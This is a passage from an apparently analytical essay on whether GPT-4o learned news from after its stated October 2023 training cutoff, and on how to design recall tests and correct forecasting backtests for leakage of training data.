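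News outlets had reported the month, the summit and the city by the end of October, so the day is the only detail in GPT-4o's answer that could point to text from November. Nothing in the answer became public after 8 November, and the answer doesn't mention Woodside or anything the two leaders discussed.

### How far a guess could get

A model trained on no text from November could still have narrowed down the day, because the question implies that a meeting took place and the hint gives the month. Knowing the month would hardly help a model trained on October's news, since the only meeting under discussion was already expected in November. It would help more if the training data ended on 1 October, the date OpenAI lists, four days before the Washington Post report. The model could still have learned the APEC dates from that data, and the hint would have pointed it to the month they fell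 in.

The schedule leaves four days to choose from, since Biden was due to travel on 14 November and the APEC week ended on 17 November. The leaders' meeting ran from the 15th to the 17th, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Biden and Xi Jinping to Hold Summit in San Francisco*, so a model that knew this could have narrowed the choice to three.

Older news also suggested a date in mid-November. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on President Biden's Virtual Meeting* (2021) announced that Biden and Xi would hold a video meeting on 15 November 2021. They then met in Bali on 14 November 2022 (White House, 2022). GPT-4o's training data very probably linked the two names to 15 November long before anyone planned the San Francisco meeting. The model could have taken the day from 2021, the year from the question and the city from October's news, and been right by coincidence.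 But the Bali meeting would have pulled it towards the 14th, so the older text doesn't favour only the correct day.

### The case for recall

Danny Halawi, who in 2024 disputed GPT-4o's October cutoff, pointed out that the model could identify Mike Johnson as Kevin McCarthy's successor as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, a change that happened in late October 2023. This is much harder to guess than the day of a summit, because McCarthy was still Speaker on 1 October and Johnson was not a well-known member of the House. A model whose training text stopped on that date would have been unlikely to name him.

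If "October 2023" means the first of the month, as in OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4o had learned something from at least three weeks after its stated cutoff. But if it means the whole month, Johnson's election falls within the cutoff, so knowing about it doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned anything from after that date.

The example also doesn't show the date of the text the model learned from. News reports on Congress kept identifying Johnson as Speaker for months, so GPT-4o could have learned this from a news page collected in the last days of October or from a post-training conversation written the following spring. Halawi's comment, as others quote it, gives neither the prompt nor the model version.

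His example also strengthens the case that the answer was guessed. If GPT-4o's training data runs to the last days of October, it may include reports that Biden and Xi had agreed to meet and that Biden would travel on 14 November. Those reports would have made the answer easier to guess.

GPT-4o's reluctance to answer is a better argument for recall. In Pęzik and colleagues' news benchmark, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 declined 99% of the questions about events after its last changepoint. A model that declines so often doesn't seem prone to guessing, yet it gave an exact date after a one-line hint. But the benchmark's instructions to every model prohibited speculation and didn't include a later cutoff. The hint may have removed the model's reluctance along with any reason to decline, and no one has measured how readily it guesses when given a hint.

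Even if the model recalled the answer, that would show knowledge only slightly past its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues conclude from the example that a model's actual cutoff may be "up to a few months" after the stated one, but text from 8 November would be enough to produce the answer. That date is about five and a half weeks after 1 October, or eight days after the end of October.

### What the refusals could hide

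Pęzik and colleagues found only one changepoint for this version of GPT-4o, on 29 October 2023. Its average score before that date was 1.46 out of 2, so its knowledge of the news was fairly good until almost the end of the month. This agrees with Halawi's example and suggests that the model's knowledge ends later than 1 October. GPT-4o mini, for which OpenAI lists the same cutoff, had its last changepoint five weeks earlier, on 24 September, so findings about one of these models don't apply to the other.

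The changepoint falls ten days before the first reports that named 15 November. GPT-4o may still have been trained on those reports, because the benchmark would probably have given the same result if the model had learned a small amount of November's news.

The benchmark has about seven questions per week, so about 30 cover November 2023. Suppose GPT-4o had learned the answers to six of them in training. If it declined 99% of questions whether or not it knew the answer, it would on average have given 0.06 correct answers for the month, which is indistinguishable from zero.

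A model may be less likely to decline when it knows the answer. If GPT-4o declined only three of the six questions and answered the other three correctly, the published refusal rate would still round to 99%. The benchmark has around 700 questions about events after 29 October 2023, and three answers are less than half a percent of those.

The changepoint would not have moved either. Even if GPT-4o had answered all six questions and scored full marks, its average for November would have been 0.4, far below the earlier 1.46, so the largest shift would still have been at the end of October. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may refuse questions from beyond its declared cutoff even though its pretraining covered them. The few answers GPT-4o did give to questions from after 29 October would be more informative than the average. Several correct answers about November and none about 2025 would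 suggest that it had learned some later news.

*The Memorization Problem* also reports no recall of economic data from October 2023 onward. Most of that data is exact figures, such as a share index's closing level on a particular day. A summit between two presidents gets far more coverage than one day's closing price, so a model could learn the summit's date from a few weeks of extra text without learning any of the prices. The late changepoint supports this reading. GPT-4o seems to have learned October's news, and if it recalled none of that month's economic figures, tests of such figures can miss a month of text that the model had learned from.

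According to a footnote in the same paper, there is no evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a model knowledge of later events. This casts doubt on Paleka and colleagues' suggestion that later user preferences could add some newer information. If the footnote is right, GPT-4o could have recalled the meeting only from pretraining data, or some other later training text, that ran into November.

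### How much one correct date is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a correct answer should change someone's mind. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of recall after the answer = odds before × P(answer if the model had learned the date) ÷ P(answer if it was guessing)

The numbers that follow are illustrative. No one has measured them for GPT-4o.

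Suppose that, before seeing the answer, a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that GPT-4o had learned the date from text dated 8 November or later, which gives odds of 0.25. Suppose also that a model that had learned the date would answer "15 November" 90% of the time, and that a model that hadn't would guess it 30% of the time. The answer is then three times as likely if the model had learned the date, so seeing it raises the odds to 0.75. That is a probability of about 43%, so a guess would still be more likely.

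The result depends heavily on how easy the date was to guess. If a model knew only the month, it would have a 1-in-30 chance of guessing the right day. A correct answer would multiply the odds of recall by 27, raising its probability from 20% to about 87%. The table gives the probability of recall for other amounts of information, using the same 20% starting probability and the same 90% chance that a model would give the date if it had learned it.

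| What a guessing model has to go on | Chance that it answers "15 November" | Factor by which the odds rise | Resulting probability of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the month | 1 in 30 | 27 | 87% |
| The APEC week, 11–17 November | 1 in 7 | 6.3 | 61% |
| The days from Biden's journey to the end of the week | 1 in 4 | 3.6 | 47% |
| The same days, with a slight preference for the 15th | 30% | 3 | 43% |
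| A strong association with 15 November from 2021 | 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 31% |

The upper rows are hard to defend because APEC had published the dates of its week by mid-September. But the lower rows hold only if a guessing model always names a day. If it declined to name one half the time despite the hint, its chance of answering "15 November" would fall from 30% to 15%. The factor would then double to 6, and the probability of recall would be 60%.

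The model's first answer is also evidence. Suppose that, without a hint, a model that had learned the date would deny the meeting 70% of the time, and one that hadn't would deny it 95% of the time. The denial then multiplies the odds that the model had learned the date by 0.74, which lowers the probability from 43% to about 36%.

The starting probability matters just as much. With a factor of 3, a reader who starts at 5% ends at 14%, while one who starts at 50% ends at 75%. So two readers can agree on how easy the date was to guess and still draw opposite conclusions from the transcript.

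### The effect of choosing the example

These figures assume that the researchers tried the hint on one event and printed whatever answer they got. Paleka and colleagues remark that the model denies all events from November onward, which implies that they asked about several, but they print a hinted answer for only one. They don't report how many events they tried the hint on, and it may have been only that one.

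The number matters because a tester who tries several events is likely to find at least one correct guess. Suppose that a tester tries five events, and that a model with no knowledge of them has a 30% chance of guessing each one, independently of the others:

P(at least one correct guess) = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

If the tester then prints only a success, the printed example is weak evidence. A model that had learned all five dates would almost certainly get at least one right, but a guessing model would do so 83% of the time. The factor is therefore 1 ÷ 0.83, or 1.2, instead of 3, which would raise a starting probability of 20% to only 23%.

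The same applies to repeated attempts at one question. If a tester samples five answers and keeps the most striking one, a guessing model has five chances to name the right day. A single question is also the smallest possible sample, and *The Memorization Problem* argues that statistics can't separate true forecasting skill from undetected memorisation in small samples from after a model's cutoff.

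### Reruns that would help

The simplest way to test what the answer depended on is to keep the sentence added to the original prompt but change its month to October 2023, GPT-4o's stated cutoff. If the model still answered "15 November", the later date could not have caused the change in its answer, and the added sentence itself or chance would be a more likely cause. If it went back to denying the meeting, the later month would matter, but it could have worked either by removing a reason to decline or by helping the model guess.

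A hint of December 2023 still places the meeting before the cutoff but no longer names the month it took place. If the model had learned the date, it should give it about as often as before, unless the word "November" helped it retrieve the date. It should do worse, and sometimes name a day in December, if it had relied on the hint for the month. This test wouldn't rule out a guess based on the APEC schedule, which points to mid-November whatever the hint.

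To see how GPT-4o answers when it can only guess, a tester could give it a cutoff of November 2024 and ask, "When did Biden meet Xi in 2024?" The two met that November, three months after the date in this version's name, so the model could not have been trained on reports of the meeting. The question and the hint would contain the same clues as before. If the model readily named a day in mid-November, its answer about 2023 would be much weaker evidence of recall. If it declined or named days scattered over the year, it would seem less likely that the original answer was a lucky guess.

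Each of these prompts needs many runs, perhaps 100, with every answer recorded. If the model answered 15 November in 90 runs and declined to answer in the rest, that would fit recall better than an even spread from the 14th to the 17th. However, the runs would not be 100 separate pieces of evidence, because they would only show how strongly the model prefers one day, and a model can repeat a guess almost every time. The table's 30% and 50% are assumptions about this preference in a model that hasn't learned the date, so the runs about 2024 are needed for comparison.

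The tester should also ask a question that doesn't assume a meeting, such as "Did Biden and Xi meet in person in 2023?" A model that had learned about the summit should still answer yes and give the day when asked, whereas one that had guessed from the original wording may answer no or mention only a plan. To measure the effect of the wording directly, the tester could ask when Biden met Russian president Vladimir Putin in 2023. They did not meet that year, so the model would be making up any date it gave in response to the question.

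Finally, the tester could ask exactly where the two presidents met. The White House's statement of 10 November gave no place, and earlier press reports had mentioned San Francisco or the Bay Area. If GPT-4o repeatedly named Woodside without any help from the prompt, that would be very hard to explain as a guess from October's news. An answer of "San Francisco" would not count against recall, because many reports of the summit gave only the city.

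## Designing a test that separates recall from guessing

Rerunning the Biden–Xi question could show how often GPT-4o answers 15 November, but newspapers had printed most of the answer in advance. A better test covers many events that nobody could have predicted and compares the model's score with the score it would get by guessing. Since no one seems to have published such a test for later hinted cutoffs, this protocol combines methods from related studies.

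### Fix the model and the months

The tester starts with one dated model version and three groups of months. For gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the groups could be mid-2023, which the training data almost certainly covers; November 2023 to July 2024, where coverage is disputed; and September 2024 onward, which came after the release. The tester uses questions about mid-2023 to check whether the test can detect recall, and questions about the months after the release to measure how often the model guesses correctly.

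The next step is to check what the model receives besides the tester's prompt. Search tools have to be off. Phan and Nguyen asked models accessed through one reseller for today's date without supplying it. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all seven attempts, so the date must have been added to its prompts. Several other models reasoned before answering 79–100% of the questions, although Phan and Nguyen had asked for reasoning to be off. Either problem could distort a comparison between prompts with and without a hint.

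The tester should also write down the scoring rules, and the result that would count as recall, before looking at any answers. Phan and Nguyen did this after a pilot and before scoring their main comparison. Without this record, the tester can too easily find reasons afterwards to drop questions the model got wrong.

### Choose events that earlier text could not predict

Sudden deaths, accidents and exact scores make good questions, while summits, elections and product launches with announced dates do not. For each question, the tester can write down the best answer a well-informed person could have given on the last day of the stated cutoff, and drop the question if that answer is correct. Ding and colleagues gave their reviewing model a similar rule. The model could accept a statement that an event was planned or expected, if people knew that by the cutoff, but not a statement that the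 event had happened.

A question should also have many possible answers, so asking for the exact score of a tennis match is better than asking who won. The news questions that Pęzik and colleagues filtered by hand are a useful starting point, though a tester would still have to remove those with only two or three plausible answers.

The date of an article can differ from the date of the fact in the question. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), a set of dated news questions, includes one from an entry for April 2026 that is about the political office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022, a fact a model could have learned years earlier.

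Ideally, each event supplies only one question, because a model that has read about a plane crash may know both the airline and the number of deaths, so the two answers aren't independent. Phan and Nguyen had 80 test addresses from only 24 former provinces, and addresses in the same province shared an answer. They therefore treated a score of 0 out of 80 as 0 out of 24, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14.2%. For 80 independent questions, the upper limit would have been about 4.5%.

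The rejected questions about scheduled events are worth keeping as a separate set, because a model that guesses from old calendars and announcements should do well on them and badly on questions about unpredictable events.

### Word the questions so that they do not reveal the event

Asking "On what day in November 2023 did this person die?" reveals the death to the model and leaves only 30 possible answers. A question with a natural but outdated answer is better, such as "Who was chief executive of OpenAI on 18 November 2023?" OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman the day before and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. A model trained only on earlier news would probably answer "Sam Altman".

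The exact date might still suggest that something unusual had happened. The tester can therefore ask the same question about companies whose chief executive didn't change, much as Phan and Nguyen included places that the Vietnamese reform did not apply to. If the model names new chief executives at those companies too, the wording is prompting it to guess.

A question can also contain its own answer. In 779 of Phan and Nguyen's 7,995 items, the old address contained the renamed ward's new name, so a model could copy it. They left these items out when comparing changed and unchanged places.

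### Add decoys

A decoy is a question about an invented event. "How many people died when a ferry sank off Crete on 14 November 2023?" is a decoy if no ferry sank there that day. The model should say that the event didn't happen or that it doesn't know. If it gives a specific number, it has made that number up, so the share of decoys it answers this way shows how readily it fabricates.

A decoy question has to mention the event it invents, so some of the real questions must mention their events in the same way and ask for a detail that the wording doesn't give away. The invented events must also be as plausible as the real ones. A model could reject an earthquake in a place that never has them without any information about recent events, and the tester would then underestimate how readily it fabricates. The tester should ask each question in a new conversation so that one answer can't influence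 the next.

Phan and Nguyen used a related check on the questions that mentioned the 2025 reform. They set two limits in advance. In models that didn't know the reform, this wording should raise accuracy on changed places by less than 15 percentage points. In any model, accuracy on unchanged places should move by less than 10 points. If the results exceeded either limit, they would report the effect as partly a result of the wording.

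### Cross event months with hinted months

The tester should ask every question with no hint, with the model's stated cutoff repeated as a hint, and with several later cutoffs as hints, including one after the model's release. The results form a grid of event months by hinted months.

The grid helps because a hint can't change when the training data ends. Suppose GPT-4o's data ends in late November 2023. The model should then answer some unpredictable questions about November correctly with a hint of December 2023 or January 2025, and almost none about later months with either hint. If the hint only makes the model more likely to answer, it will attempt more questions about every month before the hinted cutoff but get hardly any more right.

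The tester can check this method with a hint that gives an earlier cutoff. They pick events from August 2023 that GPT-4o describes correctly without a hint, then tell it that its cutoff is June 2023. If it denies the events but answers correctly again after a later hint, a later hint can get this model to state facts it was withholding. If the later hint doesn't restore the correct answers, its failure with November's events would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't know them.

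### Repeat each question and record probabilities

The tester should ask each question perhaps 20 times under each hint but count the 20 runs as one result, for example by marking a question correct if more than half of the runs are. The individual runs are still worth keeping because the model may have weakly learned a fact that appears in only three of them.

Some APIs also return token probabilities. These let the tester compare the true answer with its alternatives even when the model would decline to give any of them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on particular data, explain when such a comparison has a known error rate. The true answer must have been drawn at random from a set of equally likely alternatives, independently of the model's training. The tester ranks all the alternatives by the probability that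 the model gives them. If the model has learned nothing about the draw:

P(the true answer ranks among the top k) ≤ k ÷ number of alternatives

One example is a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. A daily three-digit lottery works the same way. With 1,000 possible numbers, the winning one would rank in a model's top ten by luck at most 1% of the time.

In most news, some outcomes are more likely than others. In football, 2–1 is far more common than 7–4, so a model may rank a true score of 2–1 first without recalling it. The tester then has to compare that rank with the ranks of true scores from months after the model's release, which it can't have seen in training. Lottery results avoid this problem, but few websites repeat them, so a model could have read them in training without learning them.

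Zhang and colleagues studied how to prove that a developer trained on a particular document, which is harder than testing a cutoff. A model may know about Harry Potter from reviews and fan sites without having been trained on the books. This isn't a problem for a cutoff test, because recall can come from any text written after the event.

### Estimate the guess rate with controls

Events after the model's release are the main control. If the prompt and tools supply no news of them, any correct answer must be a guess. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes new data from after the cutoff as a stronger control than inferring memory from unusually low loss (loss measures how improbable a text is under the model).

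Control questions need hinted dates too. If a control question asks about an event in January 2025, the prompt should give a cutoff of January 2025 or later. An earlier cutoff would give the model a reason to decline that doesn't apply to questions about the disputed month, and the measured guess rate would be too low.

Zhang and colleagues warn that text from after a cutoff differs from earlier text in topic and style, so it can be a misleading comparison. *Mind the Gap* (2021), an early study, found that language models do worse the further a text is past their training period. Guessing is also easier just after the cutoff. A month later, most ministers are still in office and most teams have the same players, but much of this may have changed after a year. If the control questions are harder to guess than the disputed ones, guesses will look like recall.

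The control questions should match the disputed ones in subject, fame and number of plausible answers. But the tester can't match how long after the cutoff the events happened. Events after the release of this version of GPT-4o happened about ten months or more after its stated cutoff, whereas November 2023 began right after it.

A comparison model can help separate recall from guessing if its training data ends before the disputed month, because it can then only guess at the same questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues list the end of the training data for 13 open models. Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 are unsuitable for a test of November 2023 because their data runs to December. RedPajama's data ends in June 2023 and OLMo-7B's in February or March, but both models are much weaker than GPT-4o and probably worse at guessing, so their scores give only a rough minimum for the guess rate. A stronger closed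 model would be more similar to GPT-4o, but its cutoff would be just as uncertain.

A tester could check the protocol itself on an OLMo model, because Ai2 publishes the model's pretraining text, processing code and training history. The tester would run the whole protocol, then search the training text for each event. If the model correctly answered a question about an event the text never mentions, it guessed. If it failed on an event the text does mention, the test missed something the model could have learned. The search has to cover the post-training data and different descriptions of the event, since an article about "the ferry disaster" may not name the ship.

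### Correct answers about events after the cutoff

Lai and Huang's results give some idea of how often models answer such questions correctly. They built FutureBench to study how models respond when a supplied passage contradicts their own knowledge. They first ran a "no-context probe", asking each question without a passage, to find out what each model could answer by itself. The prompt told the model to answer using only its own knowledge and to reply "NOT_SUPPORTED" if it couldn't.

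Of the 3,629 questions, 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the stated cutoffs of all six models. The other 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024. Lai and Huang did not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the earlier events because it was unavailable at the time.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Correct, events after the cutoff | Correct, events before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
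| DeepSeek-V3 | Jul 2024 | 1.3% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Aug 2024 | 1.8% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Oct 2024 | 1.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | Sep 2024 | 4.6% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Jun 2024 | 4.8% | 60% |
| o4-mini | Jun 2024 | 10.0% | 62% |

The models could have answered some of the later questions from older text. They could have known that Microsoft would end support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, because the company had announced the date years before. They could also have counted from the year Boko Haram's insurgency began to work out how long it had lasted by April 2026. A stricter selection of events would remove such questions and probably lower the scores.

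Other correct answers may come from recall. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, more than a year after its stated cutoff, so its training data could include some of the earlier events in the set. The 902 questions about events from December 2025 onward would be a cleaner control, but Lai and Huang report only one overall score per model.

On the same questions, o4-mini was correct almost eight times as often as DeepSeek-V3, so a tester can't apply one model's guess rate to another. These rates also come from a prompt that encouraged the models to decline and contained no hinted cutoff. Each rate is based on one answer per question, graded by another language model.

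Models don't recall everything from their training period. DeepSeek-V3 answered fewer than half of the questions about earlier events correctly. A model trained on some news from a disputed month might therefore recall only a small part of it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives a model a hinted cutoff later than its stated one and asks it 60 unpredictable questions about the disputed month. The model gets nine right. On matched control questions about events after its release, it gets 2% right. If it were only guessing about the disputed month, the tester would expect 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 correct answers.

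The binomial formula gives the probability of at least nine correct guesses:

P(9 or more) = Σ C(60, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 9 to 60

Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 60 answers are correct. The sum is about three in a million, so guessing at the control rate is a very poor explanation. A single answer, such as the date of the Biden–Xi meeting, can't provide evidence this strong unless it is almost impossible to guess.

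The tester can also estimate how many facts the model recalled. If the model recalls share s of the facts and guesses the rest correctly 2% of the time, its expected accuracy is s + (1 − s) × 0.02. Setting this equal to 9 ÷ 60, or 15%, gives s ≈ 13%, or about eight of the 60 facts.

The result depends on how precisely the tester knows the guess rate. If the 2% came from two correct answers to 100 control questions, a conventional 95% confidence interval would allow a true rate of up to 7%. At 7%, the model would get nine or more right by guessing about 2.3% of the time. This is still unlikely, but far more likely than three in a million, so the test needs several hundred control questions.

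Now suppose the tester measured the 2% guess rate without a hint, and the model gave false answers to five of 50 decoys without the hint but 30 with it. The hinted model makes up answers six times as often, so it is probably making more lucky guesses on real questions too, and the old guess rate no longer applies.

| Assumed guess rate with the hint | Expected correct guesses out of 60 | Chance of 9 or more |
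|---|---|---|
| 2%, no change | 1.2 | 0.0003% |
| 6%, three times as high | 3.6 | 0.9% |
| 12%, six times as high | 7.2 | 29% |

If correct guesses rise as much as answers to decoys, nine correct answers would be unremarkable. The increase in correct guesses may be smaller, because the model may already have been answering the easiest questions without the hint. Decoys have no correct answers, so the tester has to measure this increase by running the control questions again with the hint.

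The extra false answers to decoys make each answer less trustworthy, but they don't weaken the evidence for recall if the 2% did come from controls with the hint. The model may have learned some of the month's news and still invent details about events it never read about.

### Patterns expected under each explanation

Each column in this table describes a model whose new answers under the hint all come from one process. In practice, a hint may produce answers from more than one.

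| Measurement | Recall | Guessing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable events in the disputed month | Well above the control rate | Near the control rate | Near the control rate, with many wrong answers |
| Scheduled events in the disputed month | Often correct | Often correct | Mostly wrong |
| Decoys | Few false answers | Few false answers, if the model guesses only with good clues | Many more false answers than without the hint |
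| Events after the release, with a hint that includes them | Mostly declined | Correct mainly when earlier news pointed to the answer | Specific but wrong answers |
| Moving the hinted cutoff later | Correct answers stop at the same event month | Predictable events in more months get answers | Wrong answers spread to more months |
| Comparison model with earlier training data | Does much worse | Does about as well, if equally capable | Also gets few right |

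### The argument that one output fits both explanations

*The Memorization Problem* argues that a model's answer can't show how well it would have forecast an event that it has already read about. Suppose that a researcher wants to know what a model would have answered if its developer had trained it only on text up to date t. Call the parameters of this imaginary model θₜ and those of the real model θ. Each model scores every possible answer y to a question Q and gives the one with the highest score, S:

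wanted answer = the y that maximises S(y; Q) with parameters θₜ

observed answer = the y that maximises S(y; Q, P) with parameters θ

Instructing a model to "use only data before 2010" doesn't turn it into a model trained only on data before 2010. Nobody has trained that second model, so the real model's answer is compatible with any answer the second might have given. A correct forecast may come from skill or from memory of the outcome, and a wrong one may be an honest mistake or an imitation of a forecaster who didn't know. Economists call this non-identification, because the data can't single out one explanation even in principle. The same problem applies to a model fine-tuned to forget, since an outsider who sees only its answers can't tell whether it has forgotten the facts or learned to hide them.

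The protocol avoids part of this problem by testing only whether the model learned from the later text, which is easier than estimating how well it would have forecast without that text. Unpredictable events suit this test because forecasting skill barely helps with them. *The Memorization Problem* uses the same reasoning when it asks GPT-4o for exact share-index levels given only a date, and it treats high accuracy as unambiguous evidence of memorisation.

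The test still assumes that the controls are as easy to guess as the disputed questions. If the controls are much harder, a high score on the disputed questions could still come from guessing. The test also can't show which of the nine correct answers in the example the model recalled, because about one of them was probably a lucky guess. Predictable events stay ambiguous even after a clear result. If GPT-4o turned out to know many unpredictable facts from mid-November 2023, it would be much more likely that it recalled the Biden–Xi meeting, but it could still have guessed that date.

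Negative results are harder to interpret. *The Memorization Problem* points out that any test of memory gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored, because another prompt might bring out more. If the model in the example had answered none of the 60 questions correctly, the tester could say with 95% confidence that it would get fewer than 5% of similar questions right with that prompt. Its parameters could still hold more than its answers show. Li and colleagues found that a model can avoid mentioning later facts while its forecasts still reflect them.

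A small test can also miss recall that the prompt brings out. With a guess rate of 2%, lucky guesses would produce five or more correct answers out of 60 only 0.7% of the time, so a tester might use five as the threshold. But a model that could recall 5% of the month's facts would reach that threshold only about 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues add that tests close to a cutoff are especially weak. The developer may have collected some sources long before that date, and models tend to memorise text that has been online long enough for other sites to copy it.

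The questions about earlier months make a negative result more informative. Suppose that stating an early cutoff stops the model from giving 50 facts it can otherwise recall, and a later hint restores 45 of them but produces no correct answers about the disputed month. It then seems unlikely that the model learned that month's facts well and is only withholding them, though it may have learned them too weakly to state. Ruling out that the training data contained them would require searching the data, which outsiders can do for OLMo but not for GPT-4o.

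## Leakage in forecasting evaluations: measuring it and limiting it

A misplaced cutoff does the most damage in a backtest, because the tester counts every correct answer about an event after that cutoff as foresight. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.20 on 100 questions when it doesn't know the outcomes. If it remembers the outcomes of ten typical questions and forecasts them perfectly, its average improves to 0.18, although it is no better at forecasting. A test whose cutoff is a month too early can include ten such questions, and the tester can't detect them from the overall score.

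### The dispute over FiveThirtyNine

In September 2024, a team at the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. The bot searches for news articles, lists reasons for and against an outcome, weighs them and gives a probability. The team titled its technical report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported 87.7% accuracy on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd of forecasters. The margin of error was 1.4 points, twice the bot's lead.

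The comparison assumed that GPT-4o had no training data from after October 2023. The researchers also limited the bot's searches to articles published before a set date.

Danny Halawi then ran the team's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023, using the same models, prompts and search procedure. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the bot closed only about half the gap between that score and the crowd's. The first problem Halawi listed was the cutoff. GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had become Speaker, and according to Halawi the Metaculus dataset included a question about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) covered the bot under the heading "Probably No Superintelligent Forecaster Yet".

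One author said the leakage checks were more rigorous than commenters assumed, and another, Dan Hendrycks, defended the word "superhuman" in comments on a prediction market. There seems to be no public reply to Halawi's point about the cutoff, and the announcement contains no correction.

Halawi's result is good evidence against the claim that the bot matches the crowd, but it doesn't show that the cutoff caused the original result. His test left out the disputed weeks, but it also replaced the other questions, and the new ones may have been harder for the bot relative to the crowd. The two tests also use different measures, accuracy and Brier score.

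The search tool is another possible cause. One critic found an article labelled August 2022 that contained news from April 2024, because the publisher had kept updating it. The team's code checked some of the tags that record updates, but publishers may not fill these in reliably. If such articles got through, the bot could have read outcomes that GPT-4o had never learned. Halawi used the same search procedure, so this leak could have helped the bot in both tests, though perhaps by different amounts.

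Some arithmetic shows how much a misplaced cutoff could explain. The lead of 0.7 points is worth about 1.2 of the 177 questions, so two remembered outcomes could have produced all of it. Explaining the gap in Brier scores takes far more. Suppose the bot would honestly have scored 0.195 on the original questions too, and that the crowd scored 0.141 on them. To draw level, the bot would have had to remember a share f of the outcomes perfectly:

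0.195 × (1 − f) = 0.141, so f ≈ 0.28

That is about 49 questions, probably too many for a cutoff that was wrong by a few weeks.

Chance also affects results in samples of this size. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster with substantial random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

### Why a score before and after the cutoff is not enough

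Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's performance before and after its cutoff. The same check could be applied to the original 177 questions by comparing the bot's scores on early and late ones. However, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can suggest leakage where there is none.

In a forecasting evaluation, the as-of date is the last day whose information a forecast may use, and the training cutoff is the date the model's training data ends. In a backtest, the as-of date is often earlier than the training cutoff. If a question resolves between the two, training text from that period can reveal the outcome to the model, even if the training data never included the question itself.

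To test the usual check, they scored five leading models on ForecastBench, a benchmark that continually adds new questions. For each model, they used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff. They scored each forecast against the crowd's:

s = (c − y)² − (p − y)²

Here c is the crowd's probability, and p and y are the model's forecast and the outcome, as in the Brier score. A positive s means the model beat the crowd. Zhang and Stadie then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061, although none of them should have learned any of the outcomes.

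They attribute this to recency. Training data that ends in March includes information about who holds office and which negotiations are under way, and that information is more useful for a question about May than for one about December. Using it is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage. The argument depends on the stated cutoffs covering all the training data, which is often uncertain. In support, Zhang and Stadie report that the gaps of all five models collapse together when they compare the models over the same period.

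The quantity they want to measure is the inflation, B:

B = average of (honest loss − observed loss) over questions that resolved before the cutoff

The loss is the Brier score, and the honest loss is what the model would have scored using only legitimate information. A backtest measures only the observed loss. If a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its honest loss could be anything from 0.15 to 1, so B, the honest loss minus the observed loss, could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions makes the 0.15 more precise but doesn't narrow that range. A model that scores equally well before and after its cutoff may still have leakage, because other differences between the periods can hide it.

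### The value of a partial memory

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast, h, and the true outcome:

p = (1 − w) × h + w × y

The weight w is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if it simply repeats the outcome. The reduction in the Brier score is then:

reduction = (h − y)² × w × (2 − w)

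Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without leakage, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.36. With w at 0.5, leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, and cuts the squared error by three-quarters, to 0.09. With w at 0.3, the forecast is 58% and the squared error still falls by 51%.

The formula also shows that leakage improves scores most on surprising events that the training data covered well. If the honest forecast already gave 95% to the outcome that occurred, the honest score is only 0.0025, and leakage can barely improve it. The share of questions that leaked is therefore a poor measure of how much leakage changed the overall score, since ten remembered surprises can change it more than fifty remembered outcomes that were easy to predict. The formula assumes that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the truth, so it leaves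 out cases in which a half-remembered story misleads the model.

### Estimating leakage with a cutoff or a control model

Since the scores can't reveal the inflation by themselves, Zhang and Stadie bring in information from outside the backtest. If they know the training cutoff, they can look for a sudden change there. A model's legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. They therefore estimate:

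jump = loss just after the cutoff − loss just before it

A regression discontinuity estimates leakage from the jump in a model's forecasting performance at its training cutoff. It measures leakage only for events near the cutoff, and it requires the correct cutoff date. If the training data runs three weeks past the stated cutoff, questions about events just after that date also leak, and the jump will look smaller than it should.

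A control model offers another way. It must not have learned any of the outcomes in the test, and its legitimate knowledge must become outdated at the same rate as the target model's. For each model, the researchers calculate the change in loss from the earlier questions to the later ones, then subtract:

B = change for the target model − change for the control model

adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + B

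Suppose the target's loss rises by 0.06 and the control's by 0.02. Recency accounts for 0.02, which leaves 0.04 for leakage. Adding that 0.04 to a measured score of 0.15 on the older questions gives an adjusted score of 0.19. The method is sensitive to the choice of control. If the control is a weak model, it gets little benefit from recent knowledge, so its loss hardly changes and the tester attributes too much of the target's change to leakage.

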